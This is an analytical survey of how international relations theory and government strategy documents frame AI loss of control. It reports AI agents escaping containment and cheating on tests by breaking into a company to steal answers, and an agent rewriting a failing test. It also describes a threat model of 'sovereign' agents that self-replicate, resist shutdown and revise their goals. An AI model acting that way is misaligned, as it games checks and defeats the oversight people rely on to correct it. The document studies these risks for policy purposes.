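*Sovereign Agents* (CNAS, 2026), by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, appeared in late 2026 and is about the path to an irreversible loss of control. Its summary begins with the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026), Hayum, Egan and Withers worry more about an agent that never stops than about one that misbehaves during a single task.

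*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, explains that the report separates persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. A sovereign agent must at least be able to keep itself running on some computer and revise its own goals. It becomes more dangerous if it can also acquire resources, spread copies of itself, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.

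According to Hermes' summary, the report recommends that AI companies test for sovereign agents, that the law require these companies to report incidents, and that anyone who releases such an agent be liable for the harm it does. It also proposes a public-private group modeled on the one that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009. These measures resemble public health or policing more than war, and most of them would also help against hackers.

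The word "sovereign" comes from the theory of the state, but these agents would have no territory or recognition from governments, and they would have to pay to use someone else's computers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar kind of AI by its ability to pay to maintain and extend its own operation without human involvement. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay written after the OpenAI incident, describes the cost of computing as the main natural limit on how far such agents could spread. Many would compete for online gig work, which would probably pay badly, and some would turn to crime.

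At first, a sovereign agent would look more like a criminal gang or a small company than a great power. It would be far from the point at which Waltz thought a theory of world politics would need new major actors. Security studies already has ways to analyze non-state groups, and it could apply them to sovereign agents without giving up state-centrism. Whether that continued to work would depend largely on whether such agents stayed poor.

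### One rival or many

Treating an AI as a single rational rival makes the mathematics possible, but it leaves out factors that could matter more than the odds of winning a war. One is whether anyone on the AI side can accept a settlement and make others comply. Goldstein thinks AI systems could develop this authority gradually, starting with labor strikes against the companies that employ them and moving on to shared research, mutual protection and eventually taxes. He adds that they could fight without a government by waging a civil war, perhaps in a country with weak institutions. He notes that most wars today are civil wars.

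He also argues that his analysis applies equally to one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical ones or a coalition of different ones. This is the least convincing part of the argument. If ten thousand agents are loose and one group agrees to stop stealing computing power, the others can keep stealing it. The concessions that persuaded the first group would not secure peace with the rest, and people might have trouble telling which group had broken the agreement.

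Hyperdimensional expects agents to work in such swarms, perhaps combining models from different companies and running on dozens of cloud services. The essay proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, so that authorities could freeze the assets of those that commit crimes and let the others do business. One version would punish every independent copy of a model for crimes by some of them. This might turn the copies into a collective party, because they would have a reason to restrain one another. The punishment would work only if each copy cared what happened to the others.

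The essay also argues that banning all self-sustaining agents would push harmless ones into crime, as drug prohibition has done to people. That argument depends on the essay's prediction that no policy can prevent such agents from appearing. If companies and cloud providers could make them rare, a ban would look more sensible.

Humanity would not be a single party either. A government might shelter an escaped agent it found useful, much as some governments tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners. The essay reports that its author has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose. Theorists could add more parties to the bargaining model, but that would make its predictions less definite.

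An AI might also cause great harm without pursuing anything that people could offer it. The OpenAI agents were only cheating on a test. As Hyperdimensional points out, they did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computers, as an agent trying to survive shutdown sensibly would. A more secure test environment might have prevented the break-in, but negotiating with the agents could not have. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that calling such agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides more important issues.

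If officials treated every such failure as an act by a hostile power, they might turn to deterrent threats when they needed better engineering. They could also make the opposite mistake and repair one fault at a time while an agent planned around the repairs. The two kinds of AI may be hard to tell apart early on, which is another reason to limit agents' permissions from the start.

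## International relations theorists who reject both assumptions

Bargaining models specify the parties in advance, such as two states or humanity and an AI, and predict what each will do. Some international relations theorists object to this. They think states and machines are both mixtures of people, rules and equipment, and that scholars should investigate who or what is acting rather than assume it. Several made this case before loss of control became a common topic in the field, in work on drones, border databases and, in one case, UFOs.

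### Agency spread across people and machines

Much of this work borrows from science and technology studies, which examines how people build, use and understand technology. Many of its scholars use "agency" to mean the capacity to produce an effect, with or without consciousness or free will. Leese and Hoijtink, who edited the 2019 book *Technology and Agency in International Relations*, argue that this capacity arises when people and machines act together, rather than belonging to either separately. A drone strike, for example, requires an aircraft, cameras, software and a team on the ground, none of which could carry it out alone.

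Leese and Hoijtink take one example from the political theorist Jane Bennett: the 2003 blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of electricity. A brush fire burned one transmission line, other lines touched trees, and the remaining lines overloaded one after another. Bennett emphasizes how little people had to do with this sequence. But power companies are supposed to trim the trees near their lines, so an account that focuses on the wires and the fire can easily leave out someone who could have prevented the failure.

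The same approach challenges state-centrism. In one chapter of the book, Philipp Olbrich examines how satellite images are used to monitor human rights abuses in North Korea. The images shape what outsiders can know about the country, and people tend to treat them as neutral evidence. Olbrich argues that they reinforce North Korea's reputation as a dangerous outcast and leave less room for dialogue. If he is right, satellites influence whom governments see as enemies, rather than only serving governments that have already decided.

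Toni Erskine of the Australian National University describes a more direct influence in *AI and the future of IR* (2024). One of her examples is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret designed for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It can find, track and shoot a target without help, but the manufacturer requires an operator to enter a password and then give the command to fire. Erskine warns that this safeguard offers little protection if automation bias leads operators to accept whatever target the machine picks. She has the same worry about software that recommends targets based on people's messages, web browsing and location.

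A hypothetical example shows how much such software can determine. Suppose an officer wants to strike only enemy fighters. The software scores everyone in a city and lists the 100 people with the highest scores, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians. The officer recognizes and rejects half of the civilians, then approves the other 95 people, including 5 civilians. An engineer then lowers the cutoff, and the list grows to 180 fighters and 120 civilians. If the officer again rejects half of the civilians, the 240 people approved will include 60 civilians. The civilian share rises from about 5 percent to 25 percent, although the officer's aims and skill have not changed.

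In practice the officer would probably do worse, because there would be less time to consider each name. The officer may not know why the software scored someone highly, and a person who phones fighters every day could be a fighter or the fighters' landlord. The officer also never sees the people the software left out.

A defender of the tool framing can answer that human aims still explain the result, because the engineer chose the cutoff. But the engineer may have wanted only to miss fewer fighters, without knowing how the officer would use the list. Although people made all the choices, nobody's aims explain the extra deaths, nor do they seem to explain the school strike in Minab.

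This is a good reason to study how people and software work together, but it does not show that the software has aims of its own. Leese and Hoijtink thought that supposedly autonomous machines usually depended on people, who flew the drones, maintained the counterterrorism software and checked the surveillance alerts. Their description is less accurate for AI agents such as the one that did most of the work in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported.

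### Human, institutional and synthetic moral agents

Erskine thinks international relations theory is badly prepared for AI because it has been careless about agency in general. Theorists routinely describe the state as an actor with interests and plans, but seldom explain why it counts as one or what duties it might therefore have. Many also dismissed organizations such as the United Nations as mere instruments of their member states. A growing number of scholars now regard these organizations as actors too, so the discipline has already had to reconsider what counts as an instrument.

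Erskine's own account concerns moral agents, meaning those who can have duties and deserve blame. A moral agent can deliberate, understand what its actions are likely to cause, examine its reasons and act on the conclusions. It need not be morally good. Most adults qualify, and Erskine calls them "flesh-and-blood" moral agents. Young children can act with a purpose but are not moral agents in this sense.

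Some organizations are also moral agents, known as institutional moral agents. To qualify, an organization needs an identity that is more than the sum of its members, a way to reach and review decisions that some or all members may disagree with, the means to carry them out, continuity over time, and a view of itself as a unit. Most states and multinational companies meet these conditions. The G7 does not, because it lacks the formal structure to decide and act as one body, so any blame belongs to its member governments.

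The third kind, the synthetic moral agent, is hypothetical. One might rule it out on the ground that a machine is artificial, but Erskine points out that the word has at least three meanings:

- *Shaped by society.* A judge has powers that come with the job, so even human agents are artificial in this sense.
- *Fake.* Erskine thinks states are genuine agents, not convenient fictions.
- *Made by people and not biological.* A state is partly artificial in this sense, since it consists of rules and procedures as well as living members.

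If an entity that people built out of laws and offices can have duties, being artificial does not by itself prevent a machine from having them. Erskine excludes today's machines because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to examine and revise the code that guides them and to act on reasons of their own. The Phalanx, a US Navy defense system that finds and shoots at incoming threats, acts without human help but cannot examine or revise its instructions. Erskine takes no position on whether any machine could ever have reflexive autonomy.

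She also sees a problem with plans to build fully autonomous weapons that are certain to obey the laws of war. A machine that could really choose could also choose to break the rules. It might have little reason to follow them, since it would not feel sympathy for an enemy or need mercy in return. It also would not suffer and, unlike a state, would have no members who do.

Until machines have reflexive autonomy, Erskine calls them tools whose plans and preferences are those of their engineers and operators. This is the weakest step in her argument. The network-defense agent that learned to keep out strangers, for example, would have a preference that neither its engineers nor its operators gave it. Her own example of young children shows that something can act with a purpose without being responsible for what it does. An AI system could be in that position, and it could be dangerous long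 before it deserved blame. (The sovereign agents described in the CNAS report would come closer to her test, since they could revise their own goals, though that does not mean they would understand moral reasons.)

Although Erskine uses the word "tool", she rejects the idea that tools leave their users unchanged. People who rely on a machine may feel less responsible for what they do with it, an effect the engineer Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer". Soldiers also readily attribute human qualities to machines. In one test, a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect kept dragging itself forward as it lost its legs one by one. The colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he found it inhumane.

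Erskine argues that responsibility does not shrink when someone shares a task with a machine. She thinks others should expect more of a soldier whom AI helps to see and decide better, and more of a government that consults AI about going to war. She would also design machines to remind people of their role. The Super aEgis II does this, perhaps by accident, when it warns intruders in Korean to turn back "or we'll shoot", because the "we" includes the operator.

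### Sovereignty and non-human rivals

Erskine asks whether a machine could have duties. Wendt and Duvall (2008), in *Sovereignty and the UFO*, raise the more radical question of whether states can take a non-human ruler seriously. They note that there have been more than 100,000 UFO reports since 1947, many of them from armed forces. In 1990, for example, two Belgian fighter jets locked their radar onto an object near Brussels three times, and each time it turned violently away. Wendt and Duvall say nobody knows whether such objects are alien spacecraft, and they want to explain why governments have made so little effort to find out.

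Wendt and Duvall's explanation starts with the assumption that only humans can rule. People once believed that gods and nature shared in ruling the world, but modern states depend on citizens who see only other humans as possible rulers. Aliens able to reach Earth would challenge this arrangement in three ways. They might conquer or exterminate humanity, which Wendt and Duvall call the physical threat. Even friendly aliens would pose an ontological threat, because they would create pressure for a world government, and the identity of states depends partly on their being separate from one another. The aliens might also be so much more intelligent than people that they could rule in their own right, which would undermine the belief that only humans can. Wendt and Duvall call this the metaphysical threat and consider it the most important.

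Governments normally decide what counts as an emergency. But Wendt and Duvall argue that this authority rests on the belief that only humans rule, so a government cannot seriously investigate UFOs as a possible exception without calling its own authority into question. In their account, the subject becomes taboo and officials avoid asking about it, though they are not necessarily hiding the truth.

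The political scientist Henry Farrell criticized the article in a blog post now on the Good Authority site. He found no direct evidence that beliefs about sovereignty had caused the neglect. He argued that governments also ignore astrology and many other unusual claims that have nothing to do with who rules. He also pointed out that the United States had funded a search for radio signals from intelligent aliens, which should have been just as unthinkable if the article were right.

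Duvall and Wendt conceded in their reply, *But you wont find it that way* (2008), that their theory was unproven. They answered the point about radio signals by arguing that distant aliens pose neither a physical nor an ontological threat, and that the metaphysical threat matters politically only when both are present. This keeps the theory consistent but limits it to fewer cases. The Pentagon has since opened an office to investigate unexplained sightings, which is further evidence that states can ask the question. According to Ohio State University's *Alex Wendt on "The Last Humans"* (2026), Wendt develops the argument in a new book, where he imagines that authorities confirm that aliens have arrived and argues that citizens would doubt the legitimacy of states that were powerless against them.

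Wendt and Duvall's 2008 article does not discuss AI, but some of its argument also applies to AI. A highly capable AI would already be on Earth, could be physically dangerous, and might increase the pressure on governments to act together. If it became much more intelligent than people, it would also challenge the belief that only humans can rule. But people build today's AI systems, own them and can usually switch them off. In this respect, the systems are more like the animals in the article, whose minds do not threaten human rule because humans domesticated them long ago.

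The claim that states cannot ask the question also fails for AI, since Mitre raised the danger of uncontrolled AI before a Senate subcommittee. A weaker version might hold, in which officials can discuss a non-human rival but give it less weight than the evidence warrants. Its defenders would have to show that officials neglect uncontrolled AI more than other equally uncertain and remote dangers. Otherwise Farrell's objection applies again, because governments neglect many such dangers for ordinary reasons.

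### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) are much less cautious about calling AI an actor. In *The Digital Gorilla*, a proposal from February 2026, they divide society into people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They describe this as a functional claim that does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves rights. They count these systems as actors because the systems make important decisions, coordinate activity on a large scale and influence what people want and can choose. Their examples include AI that screens job applicants, approves loans and trades on financial markets.

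Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object to the comparison between AI and electricity made in theories of general-purpose technology. The comparison suggests that the risks depend mainly on where people use the technology, and they see this reasoning in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts many systems by their application. Under this approach, regulators tend to step in after developers have made the most important design choices. They would instead trace how each of the four actors gains and uses power, including power over money, knowledge and public debate, and build checks and balances among the four.

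The objection to late regulation is persuasive, but regulators could examine designs earlier without calling AI an actor. The examples are also weak evidence that AI is a separate actor. If a bank uses AI to reject loan applications, the bank chose the system, profits from it and can replace it. Treating the AI as a separate actor might help the bank avoid blame. Much of the power that AI seems to have belongs to the companies that build and sell it. The proposal would be more convincing for systems whose behavior their owners could not predict or change.

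The theory from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues is also about domestic government. They limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies and leave authoritarian states for separate study. A scholar of world politics could therefore accept all of it and still have no explanation of how AI affects relations between the United States and China.

### Human responsibility and loss of control

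Theorists who reject both assumptions do not necessarily fear that AI will escape control. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, explicitly set that fear aside. They worry that leaders will hand decisions about starting wars to systems that only appear to understand what they are deciding. This could happen if automated defenses responded to an attack without human approval, or if a government put too much trust in software that predicted what an enemy would do. In their view, talk of machines that think for themselves makes both mistakes more likely and lets leaders blame the machines.

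Leese and Hoijtink's work suggests another reason for suspicion. They complain that scholars usually treat technology as either fully under human control or entirely outside it. They were not writing about escaped AI, but a story in which AI simply breaks free could repeat the second error by leaving out the companies that trained the system, the officials who approved it and the people who kept it powered.

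Erskine and Miller base part of their case on the limits of language models, which they say predict the next symbol without deliberating or seeking the truth. This description, like Lindsay's point that computers don't care about anything, is a poor guide to what the models can do, because a system can break into a computer whether or not it understands why that is wrong.

People can take AI seriously as a source of danger without excusing its makers. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may be responsible even though they didn't want the bite and their aims don't explain it. A company could likewise be to blame for releasing an AI system that did something no one at the company intended. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because leaders who get used to following a system's advice may be slow to notice when it stops serving their interests.

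### Units as a modeling choice

State-centric theorists can accept much of this criticism without changing their theories. As Erskine notes, Waltz himself wrote that "states are in fact not unitary, purposive actors". He treated them as if they were because it helped him explain how the great powers behave. An astronomer can similarly calculate a planet's orbit by treating the planet as a single point, though this simplification would be useless for predicting a storm there.

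By Waltz's standard, critics must show that a theory explains something better when it includes a state's people, procedures and machines. They can show this for the targeting example, where the officer's aims are a poor guide to how many civilians will die. It is harder to show for the naval race between Britain and Germany, which Jervis explained without describing the inside of either navy. Leese and Hoijtink do not want a general theory of technology and agency, because they think the relationship between the two depends on the case. Their method is well suited to investigating a particular strike, but it does little to help a government predict how rivals will respond to a new weapon.

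The reply that theorists treat states as single actors and AI as an instrument only for convenience defends state-centrism better than it defends the tool framing. If theorists assume AI is an instrument only to simplify their analysis, they cannot cite the resulting theory as evidence that AI has no independent effects.

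## How commissions and strategy documents describe AI risk

Theorists can say that they treat AI as an instrument only to simplify their analysis. Officials who write strategies seldom explain their simplifications, but they must name threats and assign work to agencies, so their documents show which assumptions guide policy. Four questions make the documents easier to compare: whom they name as the threat, what role AI plays, whether any passage describes AI acting outside human control, and what remedy they propose.

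### American documents before 2025

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, published in 2021, set much of the pattern for how such documents describe AI risk. Congress created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Nearly everyone the commissioners worked with agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the United States urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. The commissioners feared losing the lead to China and expected AI to be a weapon of first resort in future conflicts. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to use it widely by 2025.

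They also worried that autonomous weapons might fail, or interact with an enemy's systems in unforeseen ways, and so escalate a conflict. They proposed more testing and a public commitment that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. These are an owner's worries about faulty equipment, so they fit easily within the tool framing.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in November 2024. Its leading recommendation, which Horowitz and Kahn later criticized, was that Congress fund a Manhattan-style program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies. The word "acquiring" implies what critics call the controllability assumption, that whoever possesses a technology also controls what it does. A government can control a missile it acquires, but whether it could control AGI depends on how the system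 behaves, which the recommendation did not address.

President Biden had signed a national security memorandum on AI the month before. His national security adviser introduced it in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) as the country's first strategy for harnessing AI's power and managing its risks in "an age of strategic competition". Most of the memorandum fits that description, but it also told the government's AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, if their developers agreed. Most of the listed abilities involved human misuse, such as helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The list also included carrying out malicious behavior autonomously, which a model might do without a malicious user.

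### Rivals as the threat

The Trump administration's documents focus more narrowly on foreign competition. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is organized around what the country should want and the means it has to get it, and it treats AI as one of those means. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August to support it, opens with four geopolitical trends, all of them about "potential adversaries" who invest in military technology, look for ways around American superiority, exploit supply chains and steal intellectual property. It lists AI and autonomy alongside submarines and space as areas where the United States wants an advantage on the battlefield.

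The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", applies the same reasoning to the most advanced models. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and security vulnerabilities as the new risks. Officials wanted to test American models partly because dangers found there would be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Under this reasoning, a worrying test result at an American laboratory would be a warning about China, although it might also show that the laboratory's own work is dangerous.

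The plan does discuss malicious AI, telling evaluators to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in AI from adversary countries that Americans might be using in critical infrastructure. Here the malice clearly comes from people, since a backdoor is a hidden way in that somebody put there. Export controls on chips, another of the plan's remedies, also make sense only against a human rival, because they would slow a Chinese laboratory but do nothing about an American system that its developers could not control.

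### Control as a condition of use

Officials in the same administration have written a good deal about controlling AI, mostly describing control as something the military needs before it can rely on the technology. The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. Officials concluded that such models are hard to use in defense and proposed a research program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

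A person who feared loss of control would want much the same research, but the reason for doing it determines when officials will think they have done enough. If the aim is adoption, they can stop once a model performs reliably in its job. A model that hid its objectives would also perform reliably, at least for a while, so anyone worried about such a model would have to continue the research.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers control in the most detail. President Trump signed it on June 5, and it replaced Biden's memorandum. According to the accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026), the purpose of NSPM-11 is to put the best AI "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". NSPM-11 requires AI in national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each word. A system is steerable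 if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it.

Officials accepted that an AI system might be misaligned when they included a steerability requirement in the memorandum, since a rifle needs no such requirement. The memorandum treats misalignment as a quality-control problem. Agencies must test for it, and research on it should be a priority, but the named threats are still adversaries and, less expectedly, AI companies.

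The concern about companies followed the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes this as a ban on vendors' "kill switches". He reads the standard as a whole to mean that the government must be able to cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong. That would be a safeguard against AI acting on its own. But the company that built a model may be the first to notice that the model has started to behave strangely, and under these terms the company would have to persuade an agency before it could intervene.

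The memorandum defines incident response more narrowly than control. Its definition covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. Neither the agent in the earlier example that rewrote a failing test nor the OpenAI agents that broke into a company to steal test answers had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and their performance had not degraded. An official could stretch "malfunction" to include such cases, but one who followed the examples closely might classify them as something else or not record them at all.

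Commentators disagree about how far Trump's memorandum departs from Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that Biden's testing was voluntary and ran through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump's memorandum moves testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. The newer arrangement could be stricter for models the government buys, but it offers less protection from those it does not buy, which are the ones a company uses internally before anyone else has them.

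### Misalignment as an acceptable risk

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closest to weighing this danger openly. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told its commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. It said they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The strategy does not define alignment, and elsewhere it criticizes models with ideological "tuning", so "imperfect alignment" may cover more than AI that pursues the wrong goals.

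In this sentence, Hegseth recognized the danger of misalignment but judged it smaller than the danger of coming second, without estimating either. The two states in the race example likewise rush even though they have included the catastrophe in their payoffs. Since Hegseth already notices misalignment, asking officials to notice it would not settle the dispute, which has to be about how large the risk is.

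The strategy's deadlines follow from that judgment. Under them, vendors should be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the sources of "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that Congress's deadline for a standard framework to assess the Pentagon's AI models is June 2027. Assessments of its major systems are due in January 2028. A model delivered in spring 2026 could be in use for well over a year before it is assessed under that framework, and its maker might have replaced it several times by then.

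### The intelligence assessment

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish a threat assessment every year. In the latest, from March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says part of its job is to warn of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities", the two terms in Singer's formula. Most of the report is about China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, terrorists and criminal gangs. AI gets about a page in a chapter on technology, which describes China as the most capable competitor.

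In one sentence unlike the rest of that page, after noting the worldwide interest in generative AI, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". The next paragraph is about the advantages of being first. Later they say that careful engineering should reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before the military deploys such systems broadly. They do not say what a loss of control would look like or who is watching for it.

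Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, put it more strongly when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said people had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate" Americans' interests in every domain, which makes the machines themselves the threat. She had told the senators that she was giving the agencies' views, not her own, but the written report contains nothing so direct. She then moved on to weapons design and targeting.

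Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI in the 2026 assessment as a "cross-cutting force" that shapes the other threats, and less as an actor of its own. The 2024 edition focused more on governments using AI for propaganda and repression, and the 2025 edition more on Russian battlefield uses and China's national strategy. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees the new edition as a shift toward treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. That shift would bring the agencies' view closer to Horowitz and Ding's than to the critics'.

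### A committee on AGI

Congress has shown more interest in AI that does not exist yet. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). It became law that December, under a different name, as part of the annual defense act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. They have to report by January 31, 2027.

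The law still addresses AGI, requiring the committee to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist and to study which technologies might lead to AGI. The committee must also assess whether people could override an advanced AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls". This is one of the few provisions in American law that require the military to consider whether it could stop its own AI. Congress listed the question under the effects on commanders, alongside their ability to oversee a mission. The provisions on threats cover only adversaries' use of AI, including AGI, and how to defend against it.

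Senator Jim Banks narrowed the subject further. In a letter to Hegseth, which his office published in March 2026 as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, he suggested six areas of study, nearly all concerning China. One was AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. Many people who fear loss of control regard this as the most dangerous moment, because capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to check them. Banks asked whether it would give one country a lasting lead and how Washington would know if China was close. He also asked how Chinese officials think about the risks of superintelligence.

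The committee may have little effect. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it existed, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They warn that such bodies sometimes do more to signal concern to Congress than to get anything done. Some legislators wanted to go further, and an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would give the Pentagon a dedicated "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

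### Britain, China, NATO and the European Union

The British government changed how it described AI risk more than it changed its research. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But the institute, which belongs to the science ministry rather than the defense ministry, kept teams working on AI that might evade human control. The national security strategy published that June deals with AI mainly as one of the capabilities that could give Britain an edge over hostile states, so it poorly reflects what the government was studying.

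China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards body issued in September 2025, is more explicit about loss of control than any of the American strategies. It makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle and mentions a possible threat to human survival. It calls for humans to keep ultimate control, as Beijing and Washington agreed in 2024 that they should for decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is a guide for developers and regulators, not a military strategy, and it does not show how the Chinese armed forces think about the danger.

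NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, is closer to the American documents. NATO members are concerned about adversaries' use of AI and want to adopt it faster themselves. One of their principles of responsible use, governability, requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. Like the White House memorandum, the strategy addresses the possibility of such behavior through a design requirement. NATO scientists have kept working on this problem, and GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a January 2026 study on balancing human decisions with growing autonomy.

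The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. Developers who sign the code must look for these tendencies and say when a risk would be unacceptable. But the code applies to companies, and the law behind it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European army could use a model that no one had examined in this way.

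### The answers side by side

| Document | Named threat | Role of AI | AI outside human control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | China, Russia | Weapon and source of national strength | Malfunction, accidental escalation | Investment, adoption, testing |
| US-China commission, 2024 | China | Capability to acquire first | Absent from the AGI recommendation | Manhattan-style program |
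| Biden memorandum, 2024 | Rival states, misuse | Power to harness | One item on a list of tests | Competition, voluntary testing |
| United States federal government, AI Action Plan, 2025 | Adversaries, malicious users | Strategic advantage | Unpredictability that hinders use | Evaluations, research, export controls |
| White House, security strategy, 2025 | Foreign rivals, cartels, migration | National strength | No section on it | Technological lead |
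| U.S. Congress, defense act, 2025 | Adversaries' use of AI | Future military capability | Human ability to override AI | Committee and report |
| Department of War, January 2026 | Adversaries | Means of winning a race | "Imperfect alignment", a lesser risk | Faster deployment |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | States, terrorists, criminals | Technology that strengthens others | Two brief warnings | Careful engineering, American lead |
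| White House, memorandum, June 2026 | Adversaries, AI vendors | Tool for troops and analysts | Steerability and controllability requirements | Adoption, testing, contract terms |
| White House, science strategy, August 2026 | Potential adversaries | Battlefield advantage | Overview notes uncertain effects of some technologies | Research, protection from theft |
| British security strategy, 2025 | Hostile states | National strength | Mainly the AI Security Institute's work | Investment in capabilities |
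| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Technical flaws, misuse, social harm | Source of benefits and risks | Named, with a threat to humanity | Safeguards, human control |
| NATO strategy, 2024 | Adversaries' use of AI | Military tool | Unintended behavior | Ability to deactivate |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Dangerous models, misuse | Source of risk | Named as one of four main risks | Developers' assessments and limits |

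Most recent defense documents mention control somewhere, so critics who say they ignore uncontrolled AI are exaggerating. But documents written for defense and intelligence agencies usually discuss control and threats in separate passages, and different offices have to act on each. Engineers and procurement staff have to keep AI controllable, while intelligence officers watch foreign governments.

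In *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2024), Schmid, Pham and Ferl also found similarities across governments when they studied American, Chinese and European Union policy documents. Earlier comparisons had mostly emphasized the differences. They found that all three governments describe AI as a tool for solving problems and serving their own interests, present its risks as manageable, and regard it as a military capability. The documents portray each government as the provider of security in a competitive world.

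Schmid and colleagues explain this with the concept of ontological security, which means having a stable sense of who one is, as distinct from being physically safe. New technology makes the future uncertain, and a strategy reassures the public, and perhaps the government too, that someone is in charge. They take up an earlier suggestion that states sometimes adopt strategies on elusive digital topics less to achieve a definite policy aim than to feel secure in their own role. On this account, officials would find it uncomfortable to write that an AI might escape everyone's control, because the document is partly meant to show that someone is in control.

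The study's finding about content is more convincing than its explanation of it. A government that publishes a plan for a risk has to imply that the risk is manageable, whatever its officials privately fear, or the plan would have little point. The Chinese framework and the EU code, both newer than the study, also show that governments can name loss of control calmly. Both treat it as one more risk for developers to manage. This fits the study's description but makes the reluctance to mention loss of control harder to explain.

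### What the documents are evidence of

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that officials believe what they write. Hegseth's strategy supports this, because he ranked the two risks openly and set deadlines that matched his ranking. The two presidential memoranda also support it. Biden's ordered tests for autonomous malicious behavior, while Trump's turned the subject into a purchasing standard. The form of the documents cannot account for this difference, because both are memoranda addressed to many of the same agencies less than two years apart.

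A document's purpose still explains much of how it describes AI risk. Congress asked for the August science strategy to support the national security strategy, so its authors had little reason to question the premises. The intelligence agencies say their assessment focuses on direct and serious threats during the next year, and in March 2026 many analysts would have thought a lasting escape by an AI was more than a year away. Some relevant material may also be secret, since both Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum provide for classified annexes.

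These limits are loose enough that the agencies could have included a paragraph on uncontrolled AI. The same assessment projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses extreme weather, which no adversary causes deliberately, as a driver of migration.

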